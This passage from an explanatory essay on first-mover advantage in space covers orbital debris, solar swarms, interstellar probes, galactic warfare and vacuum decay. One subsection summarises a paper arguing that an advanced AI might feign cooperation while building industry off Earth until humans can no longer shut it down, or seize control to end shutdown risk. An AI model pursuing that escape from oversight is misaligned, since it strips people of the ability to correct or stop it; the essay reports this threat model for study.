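where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is its speed relative to the fragments, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ. A rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, so at present E is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost launch in two million.

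Accidents are unlikely to block the route to space. In Kessler syndrome, collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions, which could make low orbit useless for satellites because they stay there for years. But Moorhouse finds that even on very pessimistic assumptions, E would rise only to 0.25, so about 78 per cent of rockets would still get through.

Deliberate blocking is more worrying. If E were 10, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. Moorhouse's formula gives about 59,000 tonnes as the debris needed for this, or nearly 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, if every fragment is a millimetre wide and every hit is fatal. Moorhouse reports 6,000 tonnes, or 40 flights, because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes. Moorhouse also expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times higher than the idealised one.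 Better shielding would raise it further, because a thin outer sheet can break a fast fragment into tiny particles before it reaches the hull.

The plan makes sense only for an actor that already has a self-sustaining base beyond the Earth. Rivals would probably resist fiercely. Launch sites are easy to find and attack, and rivals could launch their own craft before the debris blocked the route. An actor strong enough to defeat all its rivals on Earth would hardly need the debris. Launching from the Moon would be harder to attack, but the debris would have to slow down to settle into low orbit. This might take months of repeated passes through the atmosphere, and because loose sand cannot steer, the actor would need vehicles to carry it.

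In a reply to readers of *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse thinks it unlikely that debris would trap civilisation on Earth for any meaningful time, and somewhat more likely that a first mover would use it to make catching up more expensive for rivals. Delaying rivals could be enough to keep the first mover ahead. If equipment in space doubles every seven or eight months, debris that delays rivals by a year and a half gives the first mover time to multiply its equipment by about five.

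### Would rivals let it happen?

These advantages matter much less if everyone starts at about the same time, as the reader quoted earlier expects. Stone replies that one country might still get ahead if it already had mines and factories in space, if the others were too busy surviving to spare the resources, or if it made an investment the others considered ruinous. It might also start slowly and in secret.

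Faster machines sharpen the disagreement. The same reader calculated that a base of a billion kilograms that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years. A rival that waited a year would then be behind by a factor of 4,096 instead of three. Rivals who understood this would be desperate not to wait, but even a short delay from an election or a failed launch could be decisive.

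Building solar collectors in secret looks hard. Stone suggests that a builder could pose as an asteroid miner, turn its thin collectors edge-on to the Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun, but gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and not for long. Another reader objected that most of the technology doesn't exist, and that the people working on its separate parts have little money. Developing it quickly would take a joint programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could run discreetly. A spacecraft away from the Earth could also look for the collectors' waste heat.

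Davidson suspects that growth on Earth might settle the contest first. Stone replies that growth on Earth must eventually reach a limit while a swarm could keep expanding, but concedes that a superintelligence on Earth might defeat an opponent with a swarm and weaker AI.

### An AI system as first mover

The first mover might be an AI system rather than a country or company. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) argues that an advanced AI system might seek independence away from the Earth instead of fighting for control of it. Potapov starts from an existing model in which humans might shut the system down at any step, and the system can accept a one-time loss to seize control and end that risk. If seizing control is worth the loss, humans have a reason to strike first, which makes conflict more likely.

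Potapov adds another option, in which the system cooperates while it depends on the Earth for precision parts and specialised tools, and meanwhile builds up industry elsewhere, perhaps on Mars. Fighting early would cut it off from its suppliers, so cooperation is the faster route to independence. As it learns to make more for itself, humans gradually, and without a war, lose the ability to shut it down. Potapov thinks this could take from a few decades to a century.

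Potapov expects the main causes of conflict to weaken once the Earth no longer limits such a system, but does not claim that the system would be benevolent or lose its interest in power. The argument is qualitative, and it depends on humans continuing to cooperate even though they could not easily verify the system's intentions. The system could also take the Sun's energy for itself, leaving humanity with the Earth and less than a billionth of the sunlight, much as if a foreign power had won the race.

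### Who can reach orbit in 2026

No one has begun this race, but the first machines will need rockets to reach space, and one company carries most of what reaches orbit. The figures below come from two quarterly editions of BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026).

| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches | 72 | 81 | 153 |
| By American companies and agencies | 47 | 47 | 94 |
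| By Chinese providers | 18 | 26 | 44 |
| By Russian providers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Tonnes launched | 647 | 733 | 1,380 |
| Tonnes launched by SpaceX | 556 | 491 | 1,047 |
| SpaceX's share of mass | 86% | 67% | 76% |

SpaceX's rockets carried 2,330 tonnes in 2025, or 81 per cent of the mass launched worldwide, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026). Everyone else's carried 537 tonnes. By 14 November 2026, SpaceX had carried another 1,683 tonnes that year, a somewhat slower rate. At the 2025 pace, all the world's rockets would need about 20 years to lift the 59,000 tonnes of debris in Moorhouse's formula.

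Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, trace SpaceX's rise from less than 10 per cent of the mass launched into orbit in 2014. Reusable rockets pay off only if they fly often, and SpaceX had too few customers, so it created its own demand with Starlink, a network of internet satellites that accounted for 72 per cent of its launches in 2025. Frequent flights reduced costs, which made a larger network affordable, and Starlink's profits now pay for new rockets. Marcuzzi and Terzi warn that governments in a space race hesitate to restrain a company they depend on.

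This dominance would help less in a race for the Sun than it appears. SpaceX lifts about three times as much as everyone else combined. If it could start a swarm with three times as much equipment as its rivals, it would save fewer than two doublings, or about a year at the average rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. Controlling who else may fly would matter more. *In the Twenty-first Century, Space is the New Railroad for Billionaire Ambitions* (Vertesi, 2026) compares launch companies to the railway barons, whose power came from owning the tracks that everyone else needed. But SpaceX could not keep China out of orbit by refusing to carry its cargo, because China has its own rockets, mostly from a state-owned company that controlled 93 per cent of the domestic market in 2025.

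Companies now plan to put computing in orbit, where it can run on sunlight. Analysys Mason (2026) lists proposals for orbital data centres from SpaceX (a million satellites), Starcloud (88,000) and Blue Origin (51,600). It forecasts that about 41,000 other satellites will be launched from 2026 to 2034, and it already expects demand for launches to exceed supply. Canales (2026) argues in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* that the whole industry's schedule now depends on Starship's test programme.

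Even if each of SpaceX's million satellites generated a megawatt, together they would capture about one part in 380 trillion of the Sun's output. A swarm would need collectors made from material mined in space. Companies trying to mine asteroids, such as AstroForge and Karman+, have raised only tens of millions of dollars.

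## Who reaches other stars and galaxies first

Even with ample energy, a bloc would need a craft that could survive the trip to another star, stop there and build a civilisation using local rock and starlight.

### A civilisation in a small package

The usual proposal for reaching other stars and galaxies is a von Neumann probe, a machine that builds copies of itself from materials it finds. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how much such a machine would weigh. They take their upper limit from a 1980 design that weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself. At the other extreme, an acorn weighs about one gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They settle on 30 grams, including the AI and its robotic arms.

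Storing the information a probe would carry looks easy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that two grams of a material as compact as DNA could hold the wiring of a million human brains, along with most of the text on the open web, so living people would not have to make the trip. The machinery is much more doubtful. An acorn can grow into a tree, but it has soil, air and water around it, while the probe would probably land on an asteroid. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that could start a factory there.

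The probe could receive its final instructions after launch, because a radio message travels at the speed of light and can leave later but arrive at the same time. If the probe flies at 99 per cent of light speed, its senders have about ten extra years to decide what it should build at a star 1,000 light years away, and about ten million for a galaxy a billion light years away. They could claim territory first and choose its purpose later, provided that the probe obeyed their messages and ignored a rival's. However, Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a craft more than about 8 billion light years from home can never send a report back, because the space in between expands too fast.

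### Launching, stopping and dodging dust

Carrying fuel for the launch would be very wasteful, so Armstrong and Sandberg leave the engine at home, in the form of electromagnetic guns or lasers that turn half their energy into the probe's motion. Nobody is waiting at the destination with a second gun, so the probe must bring its own brakes. If its engine's effective exhaust speed is *u*, the relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it needs at launch:

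launch mass = final mass × exp[ artanh(*v*/*c*) / (*u*/*c*) ]

The required launch mass rises exponentially as the engine becomes less efficient. A fission rocket needs a launch mass of about 31 tonnes to bring a 30-gram machine to a stop from half the speed of light. The table lists four options, with masses rounded up. The last column assumes that a Dyson swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power.

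| Brakes | Speed | Mass of probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies in range | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| None | 0.99*c* | 1 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

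The paper's title comes from the fusion option. Craft without brakes would suit only the most distant galaxies, where the expansion of space would have slowed them before they arrived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an even lower figure, less than a minute of the Sun's output, because it counts only the kinetic energy of one unbraked probe per galaxy. If the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the same programme would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of a swarm's output. A leader would then have to choose which targets to send probes to first.

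Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about engines and dust the most vulnerable part of the design. If the fission engine were half as efficient, the 31 tonnes would rise to about 9,500. Dust is a bigger problem. At 0.99*c*, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. Getting one probe through takes e^(*dAρ*) probes, where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies the exponent is about 3.4, which gives 31 probes, rounded up to 40 in their estimate. If the dust were ten times denser, the exponent would be 34, and each of those galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes.

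They also assume that a probe can pack itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. That is believable for a 5-kilogram probe, but a 35-tonne probe that thin would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. A wider probe would hit more dust, though a heavy one could carry a shield.

Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies than between them. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching probes at other galaxies directly from the Sun may not work, and suggest staging points a few kiloparsecs outside the Milky Way (a kiloparsec is about 3,300 light years). Stopping there would add little to a journey of billions of years, but it would give rivals thousands of years to overtake the first mover before it launched any probes at other galaxies.

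### Why the first to leave may arrive second

In *Far Centaurus*, a science fiction story by A. E. van Vogt from 1944, a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled it. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls the resulting temptation to keep postponing departure an incentive trap, and shows that the postponement should end at a definite date. If speeds double every *h* years and the trip would take *τ*₀ years with today's craft, a launch *t* years from now arrives after

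*t* + *τ*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*h*) years.

Waiting another year leads to an earlier arrival only if it shortens the trip by more than a year. This stops being true when the trip is down to *h*/ln 2, or about 1.44 times *h*, the doubling time of travel speed. For Barnard's Star, six light years away, Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's answer, which is to wait about 635 years and then travel for 145. Anyone who leaves earlier should expect a later traveller to overtake them.

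Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, reports Kennedy's total as 712 years instead of 780, but thinks even that is much too long. Kennedy assumed that top speeds double every century, but they doubled about every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, there is no point in waiting for a faster ship once a trip takes less than about 22 years. Heller also accounts for the speed of light, near which speeds cannot keep doubling. The best launch speed is then about 0.2*c* for Alpha Centauri and 0.57*c* for 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light years away, and it approaches the speed of light for distant stars.

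Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate dramatically alter the results. The trend is also weaker than it looks, because nothing launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system faster.

If two craft have fixed speeds, the calculation is simpler. One leaves at speed *v*₁, and a faster one follows *T* years later at speed *v*₂. They have travelled equally far when *L*/*v*₁ = *T* + *L*/*v*₂, so the second catches up at a distance

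*L* = *v*₁*v*₂*T* / (*v*₂ − *v*₁).

| Speed of first craft | Speed of later craft | Overtaking distance, 3-year head start | Overtaking distance, 100-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 0.9*c* | 3.4 light years | 113 light years |
| 0.9*c* | 0.99*c* | 30 light years | 990 light years |
| 0.99*c* | 0.999*c* | 330 light years | 11,000 light years |
| 0.999*c* | 0.9999*c* | 3,300 light years | 111,000 light years |

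Suppose North launches at half the speed of light and South follows three years later at 0.9*c*. South overtakes North after about 3.4 light years, which is less than the distance to the nearest star, so South reaches every star first. If North instead travels at 0.99*c* and South at 0.999*c*, a century's head start lets North reach the stars within 11,000 light years first, a modest part of the Milky Way. To be first to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, North would need a head start of almost 23,000 years.

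An early launch can therefore win only the nearby stars, and the distant galaxies go to whoever travels fastest. A first mover could still win those galaxies if it already launches close to the highest practical speed, so that nobody can go much faster, or if it stops its rivals from launching at all. Stone thinks the winner of the race for the Sun's energy could stop them.

How close 0.99*c* is to the limit depends on how much more energy a higher speed would take. If Armstrong and Sandberg's formulas are extended to 0.999*c*, each antimatter probe needs about 27 times as much launch energy. Smaller grains also become fatal, so the furthest galaxies in the table need about 17,000 probes each instead of 31. Sending that many to all 4.1 billion galaxies would take about three years of the swarm's energy output. A rival could spend those three years collecting energy and still arrive first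 everywhere more than 330 light years away. On this evidence, a first mover at 0.99*c* would not be safe from being overtaken unless some other obstacle kept everyone near that speed.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) looks for obstacles that would limit a spacecraft's speed. At very high speeds, the thin gas between the stars becomes a beam of radiation that heats the front of the craft. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997*c*. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could get much closer to the speed of light before it got that hot, although the radiation would still damage it. The limit depends on shape, shielding and materials, and better engineering might keep raising it for a long time.

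### Races between unequal rivals

Sandberg argues that if two blocs launch at the same time with the same technology, the richer one wins. It can send a probe to every target its rival has chosen and use its extra energy to make each probe faster. The poorer bloc could concentrate on a few valuable targets, but the richer bloc could do the same if it found out, so the poorer one depends on secrecy or luck. Once both reach the speed limit, extra wealth no longer makes probes faster, and the poorer bloc might gamble on probes that will probably fail.

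A poorer bloc might also arrive first by stopping on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a bloc with 80 per cent of the solar system's resources launches directly at a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years at 0.83*c*. Its rival can reach only 0.55*c*, so a direct trip would take about 360 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to power a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least 7 years and at most 40.

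The example assumes that settlers can use a new star's resources immediately. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that this takes about 40 years, a delay that would probably make the plan fail at 200 light years, though not in a race to another galaxy. Sandberg also points out that the richer bloc made a bad mistake, because it could have taken the nearby stars itself. The nearby stars, where an early launch counts most, are therefore also useful for reaching the distant ones. A head start could still matter a great deal if the bloc that had it used it to collect more energy before the long-distance launches.

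### How many galaxies anyone can reach

The overtaking formula leaves out the expansion of the universe. This makes no difference within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy together. Over billions of light years, expansion puts slow craft at a further disadvantage, because it puts some galaxies permanently out of their reach.

Gravity also binds the Milky Way to its neighbours in the Local Group, a cluster of about 55 galaxies. The space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate, and Ord expects the distances between them eventually to double about every 12 billion years. The space ahead of a craft keeps expanding during the trip, so even light that leaves today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. This limit shrinks every year, measured in today's distances, because later departures face wider gaps.

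Ord estimates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within the limit, and rounds this to 20 billion because counts of small, faint galaxies are uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives about 10 billion, without a derivation. Speed explains most of the difference. Ord counts every galaxy that light could reach. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a probe that starts at 0.99*c* and coasts reaches only 13.3 billion light years, about 80 per cent as far as light. A sphere of that radius has about half the volume and, at Ord's density of galaxies, contains about 9 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg's count for the same speed is lower, at 4.1 billion, because they include only bright galaxies.

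The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. The probe can regain speed by stopping to refuel. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 0.5*c* gets 86 per cent further if it returns to full speed every billion years, which puts more than six times the volume within its reach. The gain is smaller for faster probes.

All these figures rest on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord describes this as the most widely accepted model but not settled science. Some weaker forms of dark energy would also limit how far anyone could travel. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit, and a late start would matter much less.

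### What a year of delay costs

About three galaxies become unreachable every year, only about one in five billion of those now within reach. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. The percentages are similar for slower craft.

Any lasting benefit from waiting could easily outweigh the loss of galaxies that delay puts out of reach. If engineers made a 0.5*c* craft 1 per cent faster, it could reach about 3 per cent more galaxies, enough to make up for roughly 150 million years of delay. In *The Precipice*, Ord therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

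Stars also lose energy as light that nobody uses. Ord points out that this light carries away less than a thousandth of their mass. If a later civilisation could release more of the energy in matter, for instance by dropping it into black holes, the wasted starlight would be a small loss.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argues that every second of delay in settling space forgoes an enormous number of lives that people could have lived around other stars. He concludes that someone who wanted as many of those lives as possible should still put safety first, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures put that delay at about 50 million years if we count only the galaxies that move out of reach.

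Bostrom and Ord ask what civilisation as a whole would lose by waiting. A bloc with a rival also has to consider who arrives first. If it waits a century, the expansion of the universe will put one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of its reach, which is almost no reason to hurry. But if its rival launches during that century at the highest practical speed, the bloc will arrive second at every target they share, and that might be a very strong reason to hurry.

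The incentive to launch first depends partly on whether craft are still getting faster. While they are, an early launch wins few distant galaxies, and Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait for technological maturity. But then the richer bloc would win, so a poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret. The incentive is also weaker for a bloc that would be nearly as happy with its rival's civilisation in space as with its own.

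Even a bloc with no use for other galaxies might send probes to them to stop its own dissidents from escaping there. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that sit quietly in most of the reachable galaxies and prevent anyone else from settling them.

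## Whether settled territory can be held

Police probes would work only if whoever arrives first can keep later arrivals out, and how long an early lead lasts depends on this too. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay on path-dependence that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, and the starting distribution would shape every later one. Owners could still sell stars or give them away. But if North has eight-ninths of the stars and South one-ninth, South has only its ninth to offer. It can swap stars it values less for stars it values more, but it can't expect to reach half of the total by trading.

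If attacking took fewer resources than defending, the order of arrival would matter much less, because whoever was strongest at a given time could take everyone else's territory. A single owner might also emerge this way, though not necessarily the first mover.

On Earth, defenders have never kept the advantage permanently. MacAskill notes that castles and trench warfare favoured them until new weapons appeared. The claim that space favours defenders therefore applies mainly at technological maturity, when there are no new weapons left to invent.

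### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a war between two mature civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the analysis in 2026. The attacker lives in Andromeda and the defender in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years away. Most galaxies are much further apart, so the short distance helps the attacker. Millidge considers three weapons, none of which can travel faster than light.

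The first is the laser: an attacker could aim beams from a vast number of stars at one target, with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts. Tearing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the planet would last about a millisecond. Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't fit these figures. There would be no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the beam itself.

The laser is hard to aim because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway, but a habitat that changed its speed by 1 kilometre a second could be 17 light years from its expected position when the beam arrives. Millidge therefore has the defender take the hydrogen out of its stars and spread it among billions of habitats that keep changing course at random.

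Fast projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they travel slower than light, so the defender may see them coming. If a projectile covers a distance of *L* light years at a fraction *β* of the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives earlier by

*L* · (1/*β* − 1) years.

A projectile launched from Andromeda at 0.9*c* would arrive 278,000 years after the light from its launch, a gap Wiblin rounds to 250,000. Instead of destroying the projectile, the defender can blind its sensors with a laser or burn off some of its surface so that it drifts off course and misses.

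An invasion fleet, like a settler's probe, must brake to stop at its destination. While it slows, possibly for thousands of years, its exhaust points at the defenders and could warn them of the attack. It then faces a civilisation with all its industry close by, while its own supplies are millions of light years away. Millidge thinks invaders would have a chance only after a long bombardment, or if a few self-replicating machines slipped through and multiplied unseen.

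Millidge concludes that an attacker would use more resources than it could hope to gain, unless it valued the other side's destruction for its own sake. Wiblin states the implication for first movers: "Whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it".

### Checking the physics

The laser figures need correcting, because beams of light spread. A mirror of diameter *D* that sends light of wavelength *λ* over a distance *L* makes a spot with a radius of about

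*r* = 1.22 · *λL*/*D*.

A 1,000-kilometre mirror using light with a wavelength of one micrometre would produce a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius at the Milky Way. Millidge assumes mirrors or arrays thousands of kilometres wide and spots of a few hundred kilometres, but mirrors of that size can't produce spots that small. A 300-kilometre spot needs an aperture about 96 million kilometres wide. A Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from its star is 116 million kilometres across, so an attacker could make such a spot only by keeping collectors on opposite sides of a star in phase to within a fraction of a micrometre. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, identifies the mistake but gives an aperture at least a thousand times too wide.

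Even with its spot widened to 29 million kilometres, a beam of 10³⁵ watts would destroy the Earth within hours. The defender's main protection is the size of the galaxy. Vaporising rock to a depth of one metre takes roughly 30 gigajoules per square metre. A beam of 10³⁵ watts would need about 7 billion years to deliver that everywhere in a disc 100,000 light years across, whatever the size of its spot. A beam carrying all the starlight of a large galaxy would be perhaps a hundred times as powerful, and would still need tens of millions of years. Habitats could meanwhile move into regions the beam had already swept.

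A black hole, one of the shelters Millidge proposes, would not protect habitats from a laser. Its gravity bends light passing at a distance *b* so that the light converges about *b*²/(2*r*) behind the hole, where *r* is the hole's radius. More than a few radii back, the hole therefore acts as a lens and concentrates the beam.

The projectile argument is stronger. Each kilogram at 0.9*c* carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, as much as 28 million tonnes of TNT. If the projectile can steer sideways by up to 1 kilometre a second, the defender can cancel that with the pressure of light alone, using 3 × 10¹¹ joules per kilogram, about 390,000 times less than the launch took. But a projectile with a fusion rocket as good as the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, and a tenth of its mass as fuel, could steer by about 2,600 kilometres a second. That would reduce the defender's advantage to about 150 to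 one, before counting the energy needed to find the projectile.

Faster projectiles also give less warning: 25,000 years at 0.99*c* and 2,500 at 0.999*c*. Even 2,500 years is a long warning, but the defender gets it only if they notice the launch.

Millidge's case against invaders is strongest for large fleets, but Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram antimatter probe doesn't need a fleet. Its whole fuel supply would release about as much energy as a 100-megatonne bomb, a very faint signal among a hundred billion stars. A defender would have to notice every such probe, or find its descendants before they spread.

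### Stronger attackers and unready defenders

Millidge's conclusion about war depends on the assumption that the two civilisations are equally strong. Suppose an attacker must use 100 units of resources for every unit the defender uses. A defender that devotes 1 per cent of its galaxy's output to the war can then hold off an equally strong attacker that devotes everything. But an empire of 1,000 galaxies could overwhelm a single galaxy with a tenth of the empire's output, if it could deliver that much force from so far away.

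Such a conquest might even gain more resources than it used. A war that used the output of 100 galaxies for 10 million years would consume as much as one galaxy produces in a billion years, and the captured galaxy's stars could shine for much longer than that. The defender's best response might be to use up or destroy what it could not keep. Millidge gives no ratio of the resources needed to attack to those needed to defend, so the claim that conquest is unprofitable is weaker than the claim that it is difficult.

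New settlers are also much easier to dislodge than old ones. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so nobody can occupy a galaxy of that size much faster than that. A rival that arrives 1,000 years after the first settlers will find most of the stars empty. Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two groups reach at about the same time.

Rival probes should rarely reach a distant galaxy at about the same time, however. Over a billion light years, a probe travelling at 0.9901*c* arrives about 100,000 years before one at 0.99*c*, even ignoring the expansion of space. The first to arrive could settle the whole galaxy in that time.

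Humanity is not ready to defend itself today, since it lives on one planet whose position an enemy could predict far in advance. Wiblin is somewhat reassured that nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years, and thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely.

Millidge also assumes that known physics is complete. If a small probe could carry one end of a wormhole, an attacker could send reinforcements through it, and the defender would lose the advantage of distance. The analysis also leaves out hacking, espionage and persuasion, so a civilisation that could stop every projectile might still lose its territory to persuasion by radio.

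### Closer neighbours

Most of the defender's advantage comes from distance, so defenders can't count on it between neighbouring stars or within the solar system. The table shows how much difference distance makes, assuming that a target can change its speed by up to 1 kilometre a second and that an attacker uses the whole output of a star like the Sun to burn away a metre of rock everywhere the target might be.

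| Distance to target | Warning of a projectile at 0.9*c* | How far the target could stray | Time to burn the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | 278,000 years | 17 light years | 200 billion years |
| Halfway across the Milky Way (50,000 light years) | 5,600 years | 0.33 light years | 80 million years |
| The nearest star (4.2 light years) | 5.6 months | 265 million km | 200 days |
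| From the Earth to the Sun | 55 seconds | 1,000 km | 0.2 milliseconds |

The energy an attacker needs rises with the square of the distance. Against Andromeda, a single star's output is useless. At the distance of the nearest star, 200 days of that output would be enough, and the 1,000-kilometre mirror would make a spot only 49 kilometres in radius. Defenders there could shoot back just as effectively, which might deter an attack but would not protect anything. Millidge thinks the two sides would be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with perhaps a slight advantage for the defender.

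North's solar collectors would follow predictable orbits around the Sun, a few light minutes from South's lasers. An early lead is therefore least secure in the solar system, where it begins. Even if North could hold distant galaxies almost permanently once it settled them, it could lose its share of the Sun's energy before launching anything towards them.

Some military writers argue that attackers already have the advantage in Earth orbit. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), compares the cost of weapons with the cost of what they disable. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to shoot down one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions. The 24 satellites that GPS needs for worldwide navigation would cost about $11.9 billion at current prices, but researchers jammed a drone's GPS at close range with a $420 radio.

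These comparisons are weaker evidence about defence than they seem. Goodman defines the balance as the cost of attack relative to the cost of defence, but the price of a satellite is the cost of replacing it, and protecting it better might be cheap. Goodman also uses "offence-dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, even if defence is still easier than attack.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) gives a more general reason. Defenders on land usually have nearby supply bases, places to hide and fortified positions, but in orbit they have little of any of these. A galaxy-wide civilisation would have industry all around it and an enormous volume to hide in, so Kleitz's argument about orbit is consistent with Millidge's about galaxies. Goodman also accepts that distance favours the defender. The orbital and galactic cases differ most in which side mobility helps. Military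 theorists usually think greater mobility helps attackers, who have to cross ground while defenders can dig in, but in Millidge's war the defender survives by moving.

### Weapons that leave nothing to hold

A defender that can stop others from taking its territory might still be unable to stop them from destroying it. Stone argued in 2025 that interstellar settlement would probably doom the long-term future, because a few possible catastrophes could spread through a whole galaxy from a single source. These include hostile self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

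The most worrying threat to settled territory is vacuum decay. The empty space of our universe may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a small region fell into a lower one, a bubble would spread outwards at almost the speed of light, changing the laws of physics and destroying everything it reached.

Stone argues that having many independent settlements makes such a catastrophe likely, because a single group could cause it even if most were careful. If settlers around 100 billion stars act independently, and each group has a one in a trillion chance per century of causing a catastrophe by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent in the first century and 63 per cent within a thousand years. Stone thinks the most likely motive for causing one deliberately would be to end suffering on an enormous scale.

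Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that people who could foresee the danger would probably prevent it, for example by sending AI monitors with every group of settlers. They would have time, since very capable AI will probably come before interstellar settlement. Finnveden also expects an advanced civilisation to find and destroy hostile machines before they become unstoppable, but is more worried about vacuum decay.

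Another reader thought a superintelligence would already control all settled territory by then, so nobody inside it could start a catastrophe. Stone answered that the first self-spreading mission might leave before such control existed, and that its descendants might resist being governed later. The arithmetic also assumes that settlers act independently. If the same AI system ran every colony, or if advanced civilisations came to agree on what matters, 100 billion settlements might pose little more risk than one. But any flaw in a shared AI system would then be present in every colony.

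Physicists disagree about whether anyone could cause vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, contacted 105 researchers and got 20 replies. On average, respondents put the chance that decay is physically possible at 45.6 per cent. Assuming it is possible, 11 of the 20 saw no chance that even arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger it, often because they thought the hot early universe or some natural event would already have done so. Five put the chance at 90 to 100 per cent, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow.

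Finnveden rejects that last step. Physics describes a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

The survey reports an average of 18.8 per cent for this second question, which can't be right if five people answered 90 or more. Together with the other answers that Stone and colleagues describe, those five put the average at 25.5 per cent or higher. Multiplying this by the average for the first question gives a chance of roughly 12 per cent that someone could deliberately destroy the universe as we know it, or 9 per cent with the published figure. Neither estimate is precise, because the group was small and its answers were split between zero and near certainty.

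*Destroying the universe*, an online analysis of the physics, gives an estimate of about 25 per cent. One way to trigger decay would take less than a kilojoule, but that energy would have to be in many Higgs particles, all in exactly the right state and packed into a minute space. Nobody knows how to do this, and ordinary particle collisions don't come close. The analysis gives somewhat more weight to the possibility that unknown effects of quantum gravity could trigger decay.

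Even vacuum decay has a limited range, because the expansion of space puts some galaxies beyond the reach of light, and so of any decay bubble. *Destroying the universe* also calculates that settlers who expand as fast as the bubbles could survive at the outer edge. If they are noticeably slower, they eventually lose nearly everything they settle.

Vacuum decay wouldn't give anyone territory, so it is compatible with defence-dominance in the sense used here. But a first mover that feared it would have a strong reason to control every colony permanently, or to send only machines that could not act on their own. The danger could therefore lead to much tighter central control than ordinary war would.

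### Other civilisations

A first mover from Earth may eventually meet a civilisation that started elsewhere. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there.

The model tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If life must pass through *n* very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time *t* rises in proportion to *tⁿ*. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should then appear much later than humanity, on planets around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues suggest that humanity looks early because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and anyone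 like us must appear before they do.

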